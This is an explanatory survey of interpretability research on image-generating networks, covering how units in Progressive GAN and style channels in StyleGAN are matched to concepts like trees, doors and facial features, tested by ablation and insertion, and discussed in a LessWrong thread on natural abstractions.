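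Two features of the design exaggerate the pattern. The first layer has a grid of only 4 by 4, so each cell covers a sixteenth of the picture, and even a unit devoted to lamps would score poorly there. The two ceiling units suit this grid because the top half of a ceiling tends to be wide and in the same place in every living room. The later layers shrink from 512 units to 32, so they have fewer units that could match a concept. Neither feature can account for all of the difference. Layer 4 has the same number of units as layer 1 and a grid only twice as fine, yet it has 245 matching units, compared with two in layer 1. The fall after layer 6 is harder to interpret because the number of units halves at the same point. A fair comparison would use the share of matching units in each layer.

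### Training variants and training time

Bau and colleagues used the same scan to compare three differently trained versions of Progressive GAN, each adding one change to the previous version.

The first change gives the discriminator a measure of variety. GANs tend to reproduce only part of the variation in their training data. To counter this, Karras and colleagues compute how much each of the discriminator's features varies across a batch of images, average the results into a single number, and add that number as an extra channel. A batch of near-identical pictures then looks suspicious, so the generator has to vary its output to fool the discriminator. The second change is the rescaling of activations mentioned earlier. If a_j is the activation of unit j at some position and N is the number of units, the layer replaces it with

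b_j = a_j / √((a_1² + … + a_N²)/N + 10⁻⁸),

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. Only the proportions between the units at a position carry over to the next layer. The purpose is to keep activations from escalating as the two networks compete.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give a short account of the same work in *On the Units of GANs*. In layer 4, adding the measure of variety raised the number of different objects, parts and materials that units match by more than 40%. Rescaling then raised the number of matching units by 19%. The pictures also became more realistic at each step, by a statistical measure of similarity to real photographs, so the researchers suggest that better generators have more interpretable units.

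The first step, adding the measure of variety, raised the total number of units matched to concepts by 13%, from 167 to 189, but all of the growth was in parts. Units for parts rose from 84 to 128, while units for whole objects fell from 74 to 55 and units for materials fell from nine to six. Whether this is a better representation depends on whether one prefers a single unit for a sofa or separate units for its ends.

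The evidence for a link with picture quality is also weak, since it comes from only three networks. In tests on bedrooms, Karras and colleagues found that adding the rescaling changed the same quality measure only from 4.02 to 4.01, where lower is better. They used smaller, partly trained networks, so the results don't contradict each other, but the rescaling evidently doesn't always improve the pictures much. Bau and colleagues say their method isn't meant for comparing the quality of GANs.

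They also tracked layer 4 of a bedroom generator during training. At successive checkpoints, more units matched objects, those units covered more object classes, and their average IoU rose, so object representations evidently develop gradually in that layer.

Part of the rise may instead come from how a Progressive GAN is trained. It starts by generating images of 4 by 4 pixels and gains layers as training goes on, so early checkpoints produce small, blurred images in which a segmentation network can detect little. Layer 4 is the last layer before the colour output when the images are 8 by 8 pixels, and later becomes a middle layer with ten more after it. In finished generators, units near the output match few objects, so one would expect layer 4 to gain object units simply because its place in the network changes.

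### The kitchen generator, scanned like a classifier

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues scored a generator and a classifier in the same way so they could compare them directly. The generator was a Progressive GAN trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens, and the classifier was VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For both networks, they used one threshold per unit again, set at the top 1% of its activations, and a minimum IoU of 0.04. The concept list grew to 1,825 entries, including 11 colours.

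Layer 5 of the generator matched the most kinds of object and part. The paper reports 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. These figures probably count concepts rather than units, because the paper also says that "oven", "chair" and other concepts each match many units. A chart of a kitchen generator in Bau's thesis supports this reading, as it lists 14 objects and 33 parts, with up to 18 units for a single concept. Whether the paper's figures count concepts or units, there are about twice as many for parts as for whole objects.

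The classifier has the opposite balance. Its last convolutional layer matches 51 object classes, more than any of its other layers, and 22 parts. The concept list and thresholds were the same for both networks, so neither can explain the contrast by itself. A plausible explanation is that the networks have different tasks. Detecting an oven somewhere in the image helps the classifier recognise a kitchen, but the generator has to put the oven's top, bottom and sides in the right places to draw it.

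The small masks rule out some concepts, because a concept that fills a quarter or more of all pixels cannot score above 0.04. Halves of objects fill fewer pixels, so they can score higher. In the thesis's chart, units match the top halves and the bottom halves of cabinets but not whole cabinets, perhaps because whole cabinets take up so much of a kitchen. The 2018 scan used larger masks and reported units for cabinets in a kitchen generator.

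The objects that match a unit vary in appearance, as the tables did in the 2018 work. The generator produces ovens of several styles when an oven unit is active, and stools of several colours when a unit for part of a chair is active.

Bau and colleagues then tested unit 314, which matches part of a window, as a classifier. They collected 800 generated pictures in which the segmentation network found windows covering more than 5% of the image, and 800 in which it did not. For each picture, they took the highest value in the unit's feature map. Predicting a large window whenever that value exceeds 8.03 is right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test ignores where the window is, so it complements the IoU, which depends on location.

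An accuracy of 78.2% makes unit 314 a useful sign of a window, but it would leave about 350 errors among 1,600 pictures. Some of the errors are pictures with a large window in which unit 314 isn't active at all. Bau and colleagues show two of these and infer that other units can produce windows too.

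## Switching units off and on to test whether they cause the object, 2018–2020

The kitchen generator can draw a window while its window unit, 314, is inactive. A unit could also be active on every window without helping to draw any of them. IoU does not reveal either problem. Researchers can test what a unit contributes by overwriting its activations partway through the generator and letting the remaining layers finish the picture.

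### How a well-matched unit can fail to matter

Suppose three units in a layer all have an activation of 1.2 wherever a tree will appear and 0 everywhere else, so all three have the same IoU with trees. The next layer draws a tree wherever units 1 and 2 add up to more than 1, and gives unit 3 a weight of zero. Setting unit 3 to zero changes nothing. Setting only unit 1 or only unit 2 to zero also changes nothing, because the other is enough by itself. The trees disappear only when units 1 and 2 are both set to zero, so anyone who switched off one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

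A unit that matches a concept poorly can also contribute a lot to generating that concept. In the earlier example of a network whose units carry t + b and t − b, the first unit is active on both trees and buildings. The building pixels lower its IoU with trees, but zeroing the unit would halve the signal for both trees and buildings.

Real classifiers show a similar gap between how well a unit matches a concept and how much switching it off affects the output. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off the units of an AlexNet one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on each of 365 scene categories. Switching off a unit that is active on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Switching off units with a higher concept IoU tended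 to reduce accuracy more on the worst-hit category, but this link was weaker than the one for class selectivity, which measures how much more active a unit is on one category of scene than on the rest. Zhou and colleagues infer that units matching a concept contribute to many categories, which is plausible for beds, since they help to identify several kinds of room.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that were individually most important for recognizing ski resorts. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

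### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

In a generator, the researcher looks for changes in the picture instead of changes in accuracy. Write r(U, P) for the activations of the units U at the grid positions P, and r(rest) for everything else in the layer, which includes the other units at P and all units at other positions. With f again standing for the remaining layers, Bau and colleagues define three versions of the same picture:

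original: x = f(r(U, P), r(rest))

ablated: x_a = f(0, r(rest))

inserted: x_i = f(k, r(rest)).

Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, so they add nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer. Insertion sets them to a fixed high value k, which depends on the unit and the concept. The units cause the object if it disappears from the ablated image x_a and appears in the image x_i produced by insertion.

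To turn this into a number, they use the average causal effect (ACE), a standard measure from the statistics of cause and effect:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

Here s_c indicates whether the segmentation network detects concept c at P, and E is the average over random inputs and positions. Common objects would get larger values than rare ones, so the result is divided by E[s_c(x)], the concept's average presence in the original pictures.

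Suppose trees cover 10% of the tested area in the original pictures, 4% with the units off and 30% with the units on. The difference is 26 percentage points, and dividing by 10% gives an ACE of 2.6. One can split it into two parts:

(30/10 − 1) + (1 − 4/10) = 2.0 + 0.6.

The 2.0 measures how many trees the units can add, and the 0.6 is the share of existing trees that disappears when the units are switched off. A set of units could therefore have an ACE of 2.0 even if switching it off removed no trees. The published results for removal report only how much disappears, as a share of pixels, which shows whether the generator normally relies on the units.

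If zeroing any 20 units spoiled the whole picture, ablation would be weak evidence that particular units cause trees. Bau and colleagues found some evidence against this general damage when they tested units that cause visual artefacts. As a baseline, they zeroed 20 randomly chosen units, and a standard measure of the distance between generated images and real photographs went from 43.16 to 43.17. The measure could miss a few lost trees, but it would show general damage.

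### Searching for a causal set

The researcher needs a set of units that work together, but a layer of 512 units has more than 10³⁵ sets of 20, too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit u a weight α_u between 0 and 1, which sets how far to force that unit, and adjust all 512 weights together by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it.

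The researchers set the value of k for each unit using pictures that contain the concept. For doors, k_u is the average activation of unit u in grid cells with doors, weighted by how much of each cell the door covers. If a unit has an activation of 6 in a cell that a door fills and 2 in a cell that a door covers by a quarter, the average is (1 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 5.2. Forcing all 512 units in a cell to their door values usually produces a door, so the search is used to find which of the 512 are needed.

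The weights start from the overlap scores:

α_u = IoU(u, c) / (the highest IoU of any unit with c).

The best-matching unit starts at 1, and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5. The search then makes two partly altered versions of each picture. At the chosen positions, unit u's activation r_u becomes

(1 − α_u) r_u in the partly ablated version, and

α_u k_u + (1 − α_u) r_u in the partly inserted version.

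With r_u = 3, k_u = 10 and α_u = 0.25, the two values are 2.25 and 4.75. A weight of 0 leaves the unit unchanged in both versions, and a weight of 1 gives full ablation and full insertion. The two values differ by α_u k_u, so a larger weight means a larger contrast between "off" and "on".

Each position P is a single cell of the grid. Most cells are uninformative about a rare concept. In a church picture, for example, no door will appear in the large areas of sky, grass and trees under any setting. The researchers therefore draw half of the positions for the search from cells where the concept is present, to test removal, and half from cells where it is absent but would appear if all the units were set to k, to test insertion. To evaluate the final set of units, they ablate it over the whole grid or insert it at single cells sampled uniformly from all positions, so the reported effects do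 not depend on the favourable sample used in the search.

Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ ‖α‖₂,

where δ(α → c) is the ACE computed from the two partly altered versions, ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Without this L2 penalty, setting nearly every weight to 1 would be a good solution, because forcing the whole layer to its door values makes doors. After each step, the procedure resets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. (A yes-or-no mask has no useful gradient, so the search presumably relies on the segmentation network's degree of confidence.)

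The penalty shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it barely affects small weights and tends to leave many of them just above zero. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero. They use the same number throughout so that they can compare concepts and generators on equal terms, and it isn't an estimate of how many units produce a door or a tree.

The search could find weights that change the segmentation network's output more than they change what a person would see. Using only 512 weights, shared across all pictures, limits this risk, and the objects visibly appear and disappear in the published examples. However, the same network guides the search and measures its success, which biases the results in favour of the selected units.

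### Ranking by overlap or by effect

The search's learned weights give a second way to rank units for a concept, besides IoU. Bau and colleagues compared the two rankings on a church generator by ablating successively larger sets of tree units. Ranking by learned weight gave the stronger effect, though they present the comparison only as a pair of curves. The two rankings aren't independent, because the search starts from the IoU scores, which favors units with a high IoU.

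For the main generator experiments in the 2020 paper, the researchers returned to IoU and chose the 20 units with the highest scores. The paper's painting tool uses the same rule. A user picks a concept such as "dome" and paints on a church picture. The tool forces the 20 dome units on under the brush, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. In one example, a dome replaces a steeple. Ranking by IoU takes less computation than the search because the scan already yields the scores, whereas the search has to run the generator and the segmentation network many times for each concept. For trees and doors, at least, the IoU ranking evidently finds units with large effects, even if some of them contribute little.

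### Which objects disappear

In the 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in layer 4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees and set the top 20, or 4% of the layer, to zero. Across 10,000 random pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Trees were fewer and smaller, but the pictures looked about as realistic as before, and other objects such as buildings stayed as they were. These units therefore help cause trees to appear and aren't merely correlated with them.

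Almost half of the tree area remains, however, so the result only partly fits the idea that a short list of units produces the trees. The layer may have more tree units beyond the top 20, or part of the signal may be spread thinly over units that match no concept well.

Where a tree disappears, the walls and windows of a building often appear. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator computes details of the scene that the finished picture hides. The ablation leaves the other 492 units in layer 4 unchanged, so they must already contain the information that determines the new wall. This does not establish that layer 4 had represented those particular windows behind the tree, because the later layers might extend the visible part of the building into any area without a tree signal. In both cases the generator treats the tree and the building as separable, which it would not do if it were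 reproducing memorised pictures.

Some objects are much harder to remove than others. Bau and colleagues ran the search for five kinds of object in a generator of conference rooms, switched off 20 units for each, and measured how much of the object disappeared across 1,000 pictures. People, curtains and windows lost most of their pixels. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

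The result also depends on the type of scene. They repeated the window test in generators for five kinds of scene, and windows were easiest to remove in conference rooms. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Sometimes a window shrank or was replaced by something similar, such as a painting. Counting window pixels scores such a replacement as a successful removal, even though the generator still draws a bright rectangle on the wall.

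Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training photographs of that kind of room contain it. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator has seldom had to produce these rooms without them. Redundancy would explain the result equally well. If chairs depend on 60 units and curtains on 15, removing 20 will erase the curtains but only thin out the chairs. This is plausible for some furniture, since the scan found 65 units for sofas in one layer of the living-room generator. Ablating increasingly large sets of chair units would help separate the two explanations. If the chairs disappeared once enough units were off, and left a convincing empty room, then the limit of 20 units had prevented their removal.

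### Doors on walls but not in the sky

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object where there was none. In their first experiments, Bau and colleagues took the 20 door units the search had found in layer 4 of a church generator and set them to their average door values at a single cell of the grid. This added a different door to each of five buildings, with a size, angle, material and style that suited the building. Where a door already existed, the insertion could enlarge it.

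The forced activations were the same each time, so the differences between the doors must come from the rest of the layer. The 20 units control whether a door appears at roughly this place, and the surrounding activations control what it looks like. Doors therefore don't fit a strict version of the split described at the start, in which an object depends almost entirely on its own units.

In most places the same insertion produces no door. It works on buildings, particularly where there is a window or brickwork, but fails in the sky and on trees. The 2020 paper repeats the test on a larger scale, with 10,000 pictures and an insertion at every position of the 8-by-8 grid, or 640,000 insertions in total. It uses the 20 units with the highest IoU and sets each one to the level that only the top 1% of its activations exceed. Doors are again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of existing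 windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky, so the pattern evidently doesn't depend on one way of choosing the units or the value they are set to.

The segmentation network learned from real photographs, in which doors don't float in the sky, so it might miss a door that the generator drew there. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in another measurement by using the generator's later layers instead of the detector. They inserted the door units at single cells of layer 4 and recorded how much each channel changed in every later layer. Because channels differ in scale, they divided each change by the channel's average size before averaging over the layer.

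The effect of the insertion grew through the layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the last layer before the colours, the effect was larger when the insertion was near a building and smaller when it was near trees and sky. The later layers respond differently to the same door signal depending on what surrounds it, and in the sky too little of the signal remains to make a visible door. Bau and colleagues describe this as later layers vetoing a choice made in layer 4.

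The insertion experiments don't show how the later layers suppress the signal. The cause is probably partly in the cell itself. The insertion changes 20 units there and leaves the other 492 at their values for sky, so the next layer receives a mixture that rarely or never occurred in training. A failed insertion in the sky therefore shows that changing these 20 units is not enough to produce a door there, but a different combination of values in layer 4 might still produce one.

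### The LessWrong dispute over tree units

In 2020, John Wentworth asked on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI safety, whether a network trained only to model data might represent human values in a form simple enough for people to locate. He used trees as an easier case. He argued that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no simple part of the simulation corresponds to "tree". Yet in whole classes of trained networks, the concept is just the activation of one neuron, one channel or one direction among a few neurons, which he illustrated with the generator's tree units.

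Wentworth explained this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, his term for a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact pattern of the bark has no predictable effect on anything at a distance, so a system with limited capacity gains little from passing it along. Many different networks should therefore arrive at much the same concept. He gave about a 70% chance that human values would also have a simple form in a broad class of networks, but was much less confident that this would be enough to make an AI system safe.

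A commenter doubted the example because the grass also looked brown in the picture with few trees, so the unit might encode green things rather than trees. Wentworth replied that the pictures came from a GAN, and that if the generator represented a tree only as a "green thing", the discriminator should be able to exploit the mistake. The commenter answered that a good generator must represent trees somewhere, though possibly in a complicated and indirect form, and that the doubt was about the particular unit the researchers had picked. Wentworth accepted this as plausible.

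The commenter was right about the discriminator. It receives only finished images, so it can penalise bad trees but not how the generator divides computation among its units, since different divisions can produce the same trees.

The ablations are better evidence against the "green things" reading, at least in its simple form. If the 20 units controlled only colour, switching them off should turn the trees brown or grey but not remove them. Instead the trees shrink or disappear, and walls and windows take their place. The scan also found a separate unit for grass in a church generator. The units could still encode a concept somewhat broader than "tree", such as foliage, which would fit the brown grass. A direct test would be to count the grass pixels before and after the ablation and measure how their colour changes.

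How simple the form is depends on the definition of simple. Twenty units out of 512 is a short list, and Wentworth allowed for a direction among several neurons as well as a single neuron. But zeroing those 20 units leaves 46.7% of the tree area in place, so much of what produces trees lies outside the list. Another commenter pointed out that the network had learned only how trees look in pictures, which might not carry over to trees described in other ways, such as by the positions of their atoms.

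In the same thread, Wentworth said that a category can be precise even though logs, saplings and bushes are hard to classify. He compared it to a cluster of points in a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and spread have exact values even if some points could belong to a neighbouring cluster. The first commenter objected that this works for bell-shaped clusters, because enough data will separate a mixture of them in only one way, but not for every shape. For example, an L-shaped region can be cut into two rectangles in two ways. The commenter therefore predicted that if one found the tree neuron in each of two networks with different training data, and ideally different designs, and showed both networks something only partly like a tree, the two neurons would often give considerably different measures of how tree-like it was.

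The ablations do not test this prediction, since they measure how much one church generator's output changes, mostly on ordinary trees. A generator cannot take a picture of a bush as input, so to test the prediction one would first have to find activations in each of the two generators that produce nearly the same bush, and then compare how active their tree units are.

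## Finding style channels in StyleGAN with gradient maps and example images, 2020–2023

Progressive GAN receives its random numbers only at the first layer. StyleGAN, Nvidia's next design, uses them at every layer to set multipliers for the feature maps. Each multiplier, called a style channel, is a single number that scales one feature map equally at every position. A style channel therefore has no grid of its own to enlarge, threshold and compare with a mask, so researchers needed another way to find which part of the picture it affects.

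### One number for a whole feature map

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, modified Progressive GAN by changing how the input enters the generator. An extra eight-layer network turns the 512 random numbers, z, into another 512, called w. Each generator layer then computes its own styles from w with a learned linear formula. After this change, feeding z into the first layer no longer improved the pictures, so the researchers removed that input. Every picture starts from the same learned grid of 4 by 4 cells and 512 channels. The styles determine the rest, except for small random details such as the placement of individual hairs, which come from separate noise inputs.

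The first StyleGAN adjusts each feature map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies it by one style number and adds another. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced blob-shaped marks in the pictures to this adjustment and replaced it in StyleGAN2, where each feature map has just one style number. Let w_ijk be the weight that links input map i to output map j at position k of the filter, and let s_i be the style channel for map i. The layer uses the weights

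w″_ijk = s_i w_ijk / √(Σ (s_i w_ijk)² + ε),

where the sum runs over i and k, and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying the weights by s_i has the same effect as multiplying the whole of feature map i by s_i. The division keeps output map j at roughly the same overall strength, which matters because a style can amplify a map tenfold or more.

A multiplier can still have a local effect. If a feature map is zero everywhere except on the mouth, doubling its style channel doubles the values on the mouth and leaves the rest at zero. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) looked for such channels in *StyleSpace Analysis*. A StyleGAN2 that generates 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 6,048 style channels for feature maps and 3,040 more for the layers that convert feature maps into colours.

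### Gradient maps and a vote over 1,000 pictures

A gradient map shows how strongly each pixel would change if one style channel changed slightly. Wu and colleagues compute it by back-propagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training networks. Each pass gives the derivatives of one output number with respect to all the style channels, so the number of passes grows with the number of pixels. To limit this, they compute the maps on a 32 by 32 grid. A segmentation network labels the same image, and each grid cell takes the most common label among its pixels.

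Write G_u for the gradient map of channel u in one picture, and M_c for the mask of region c. The overlap coefficient is

OC(u, c) = |(G_u > t) ∩ M_c| / |M_c|^d, with d = 2.

They set the threshold t separately for each picture, channel and region, so that the gradient mask covers as many cells as the region does. If the mouth covers 20 cells, the gradient mask consists of the 20 cells with the strongest gradients. This keeps a channel from getting a low score just because its mask is smaller than the region.

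The exponent d corrects for the size of the region. With d = 1, the coefficient would be the share of the region that the gradient mask covers, which tends to be high for large regions by chance. A randomly placed mask of m cells would share about m²/1,024 cells with a region of m cells. Dividing this overlap by m² gives 1/1,024 for every region, so with d = 2 the coefficient is proportional to the ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap expected by chance.

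Suppose the hair covers 300 cells and its gradient mask overlaps 240 of them, while the mouth covers 20 cells and its gradient mask overlaps 5. With d = 1, the hair scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.25. With d = 2, the mouth scores higher, because its overlap is 12.8 times the chance level and the hair's is only 2.7 times. Wu and colleagues chose d = 2 because it balanced small and large areas well in practice. But it puts large regions at a disadvantage, since even a perfect match with the hair here would reach only 3.4 times chance. A channel that changes all of the hair, but most strongly a few cells beside the ear, could be labeled "ear".

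They repeat the calculation for 1,000 random pictures and record the region with the highest overlap for each channel in each picture. A channel counts as locally active if the same region ranks first in most pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region. The rule requires this consistency across pictures instead of a minimum overlap, whereas the earlier work used fixed IoU cut-offs.

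### Local channels in faces, cars and bedrooms

Wu and colleagues applied the test to three generators. For the face generator, they used a segmentation network trained on labelled portraits. For the other two, they used the same type of network as *GAN Dissection*.

| Generator | Style channels for feature maps | Locally active | Share | Regions with the most local channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
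| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | Bed (27.6%) |

Most of the local channels are in the middle layers, like the object units in Progressive GAN. None of the 3,040 colour-output channels passed the test. Random changes to them altered only colour, mainly in the centre of the object at the coarsest layers and across the whole picture at the finest layers.

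The shares are hard to compare between generators because the lists of regions differ. The face photographs are also aligned, so the mouth is in nearly the same place in every picture. A channel tied to that place would pass the vote for "mouth" regardless of what appeared there. The position of the bed varies much more between pictures, so a channel that follows the bed through most of 1,000 pictures is stronger evidence for a link with the object.

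Channels with local effects also don't always change something people can name. Wu and colleagues raised and lowered the most local channels for nine regions of the face pictures and judged the results by eye. They called 62 of the 90 channels meaningful when they took the top ten for each region, and 103 of 180 when they took the top twenty. Within the top twenty, the count ranged from 19 for eyebrows to six each for eyes and ears. The meaningful channels can be very specific, with separate ones for whether the ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring.

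Similar channels also appear in generators trained on other sets of photographs. *StyleAlign* (2021) reports that channels in the face generator kept their function after further training on other collections of faces. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes channels that control mouth opening and eye direction in a generator of macaque faces.

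### How well style channels separate attributes

The 512 numbers of w determine every style, so the style channels add no information about the picture. Wu and colleagues tested whether the style channels arrange the same information more conveniently. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each with 40 classifiers for attributes such as grey hair or smiling. They kept the 31 attributes for which at least 5% of the faces were positive and at least 5% negative, and for each attribute used only the clearest 2% of examples on either side. They then trained models to predict the attributes from z, from w and from the style channels.

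Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, describe the result. Disentanglement is high if each number is linked to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute is linked to at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
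| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show the difference between containing information and encoding it in single units. Attributes can be predicted from w almost as accurately as from the style channels, but single numbers in w correspond much less closely to single attributes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network's structure, in which a number in w affects the styles of entire layers, while a style channel affects only one feature map. However, the scores come from 31 face attributes, and they measure how well the numbers predict an attribute, not the effect of changing those numbers.

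The style channels also scored higher for disentanglement than W+ (0.63 versus 0.54), an expanded version of w with a separate list of 512 numbers for each layer. To test W+, the researchers had to combine unrelated lists, and the resulting pictures looked less natural. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) repeats the measurements on the later StyleGAN3 and warns that the classifiers score such pictures inaccurately. The style channels again scored highest, by a wider margin over w than in StyleGAN2.

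### Finding a channel from example images

A gradient map can show that a channel affects the hair, but not whether it makes the hair grey or curly. Wu and colleagues' second method replaces the map with pictures that have the attribute of interest. If 20 grey-haired faces share an unusual value of one style channel, that channel is probably related to grey hair.

Let μ_u and σ_u be the mean and standard deviation of channel u over all generated pictures. The value s_u in an example picture becomes

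δ_u = (s_u − μ_u) / σ_u,

and the relevance of the channel is

θ_u = |mean of δ_u over the examples| / standard deviation of δ_u over the examples.

Suppose the examples lie on average two standard deviations above the population mean in both channel A and channel B, but their δ values have a standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 2 in B. Then θ is 4 for A and 1 for B. Dividing by the spread ranks channels where nearly all the examples differ from the population by a similar amount above channels where a few extreme images produce most of the difference.

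The researchers first used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and checked the top 30 channels for each by hand. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did so. They then drew sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, and counted a success if the top five channels included one already confirmed to control the attribute. With 20 examples, the success rate exceeded 92% when they searched only channels that were locally active in the relevant area, such as the mouth for smiling. An earlier method, InterFaceGAN, needs about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without it. The 92% rate comes from three attributes already known to have a controlling channel, so it is weak evidence of the success rate for an arbitrary attribute.

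Because the ratio θ measures association, it can rank channels for correlated attributes highly. People with grey hair also tend to have wrinkles, so channels for wrinkles can rank high among grey-haired examples, and only the manual check removes them. For eyeglasses, the confirmed channels ranked first, third, fourth and sixth. Wu and colleagues say such correlations explain why ten attributes had no channel of their own. For instance, "high cheekbones" goes with smiling, and looking young depends on wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, they had found channels with gradient maps but not with example images.

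In *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023) replaced the comparison of averages with a classifier's gradient. If F(x) is the classifier's score for an attribute in picture x, then ∂F(x)/∂s_u measures how much a small change in channel u would raise the score. They average this over 20 to 50 pictures that have the attribute and take the largest values within each layer. Averaging matters because a single picture reveals only some of the channels. For example, a picture of black hair revealed a channel for black hair but not one for red.

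Yan and colleagues report editing about 35 facial attributes this way, including age. To compare channels, they divide the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others, all measured by classifiers. Their channel for smiling scored 8.42, compared with 2.46 for the StyleSpace method, and the two methods tied at 8.03 for black hair. For eyeglasses, their method scored 7.31 and StyleSpace scored 0.53, from which they conclude that StyleSpace fails to detect the relevant channels. That conclusion is too strong, because two of the three eyeglass channels they list are also among the four that Wu and colleagues had confirmed. The low score probably reflects which channel happened to rank first in that test.

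The two methods also agree on the top channel for smiling, lipstick, goatees and gender. This is good evidence that these channels matter because the methods use different calculations, although both depend on classifiers trained on the same set of labelled faces. Yan and colleagues' second-ranked channel for goatees is the gender channel, presumably because a more masculine face raises the goatee score. A gradient measures a channel's real effect on the classifier's score, but that score also reflects other features the classifier associates with the attribute.

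### Regions from the generator's own activations

Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, had already found regions without a segmentation network. They took the first StyleGAN layer with a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell has a list of activations, one per channel. They generated 200 pictures, pooled the lists from all cells, and grouped them with spherical k-means, which compares lists by the angle between them and ignores their magnitude. The procedure doesn't use a cell's position or which picture it comes from. Even so, the groups matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. A person then names the groups after looking at five to ten pictures. The researchers chose the layer and the number of groups by eye to get the most meaningful result, so the good match is partly due to that choice.

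To connect channels with regions, they compute

M(k, c) = (1 / NHW) Σ A_c² U_k,

where A_c is the activation of channel c after adjustment to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, U_k is 1 in cells of group k and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all N pictures and all H × W cells. M is the share of the channel's squared activation that falls in the group. To give one face the eyes of another, Collins and colleagues copy the styles of the channels with the highest M for eyes. Over 50,000 edited faces, changes to the eyes and the mouth stayed local, but a new nose slightly altered other parts of the face.

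M is a sensible measure of where a style channel acts in the first StyleGAN, because the style multiplies the adjusted activations. StyleGAN2 does not subtract the mean, so M can be misleading there. For example, a feature map might be 0 on the mouth, which covers 5% of the cells, and 1 everywhere else. After the adjustment, 95% of its squared activation lies on the mouth, even though scaling the original zeros has no effect there. *StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) extended the clustering to all 6,048 channels of StyleGAN2 at once by enlarging every feature map to the size of the largest.

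Clustering assigns a meaning to the whole list of activations in a cell, and one can also edit an image by changing the whole list. *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024) paints by overwriting every channel at a position and reports that this can place a structure in any context. This suggests that attempts to insert doors in the sky failed partly because they left the other channels unchanged.

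### Where a channel is active and where it has an effect

An activation map and a gradient map answer different questions. Write F_u(p) for the activation of feature map u in cell p, and m_u(p) = s_u F_u(p) for the same value after scaling. Leaving aside the division that keeps the output maps at a steady strength, the gradient at pixel q is

∂x(q)/∂s_u = Σ F_u(p) · ∂x(q)/∂m_u(p),

with the sum over all cells p. The activation map shows only the first factor. The second factor is the influence that later layers give that cell over the pixel. The two maps agree when every active cell mainly affects the pixels beneath it, and to a similar degree.

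The activation map and the gradient map differ when later layers don't use the feature map. Unit 3 in the earlier three-unit example is active on every tree, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero, so its gradient map would be blank. They can also differ in shape. For example, a channel that widens the lips may be active on the whole mouth while the pixels change only along the outline. Some effects also fall outside the active area, because the filters spread each cell's influence to its neighbours, and because raising one style in StyleGAN2 slightly weakens the other input maps everywhere.

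A gradient map can also miss a unit's effect. In the same example, units 1 and 2 together far exceed the level needed for a tree, so a slight change to either has no effect and both gradient maps are blank. Larger changes can reveal what a gradient misses. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) shifts each style channel up and down by a set amount, measures how the picture changes, and groups channels with similar effects. But changing a multiplier cannot reveal what a unit would do in cells where its activation is zero. That requires writing a value into those cells, as in the door insertions.

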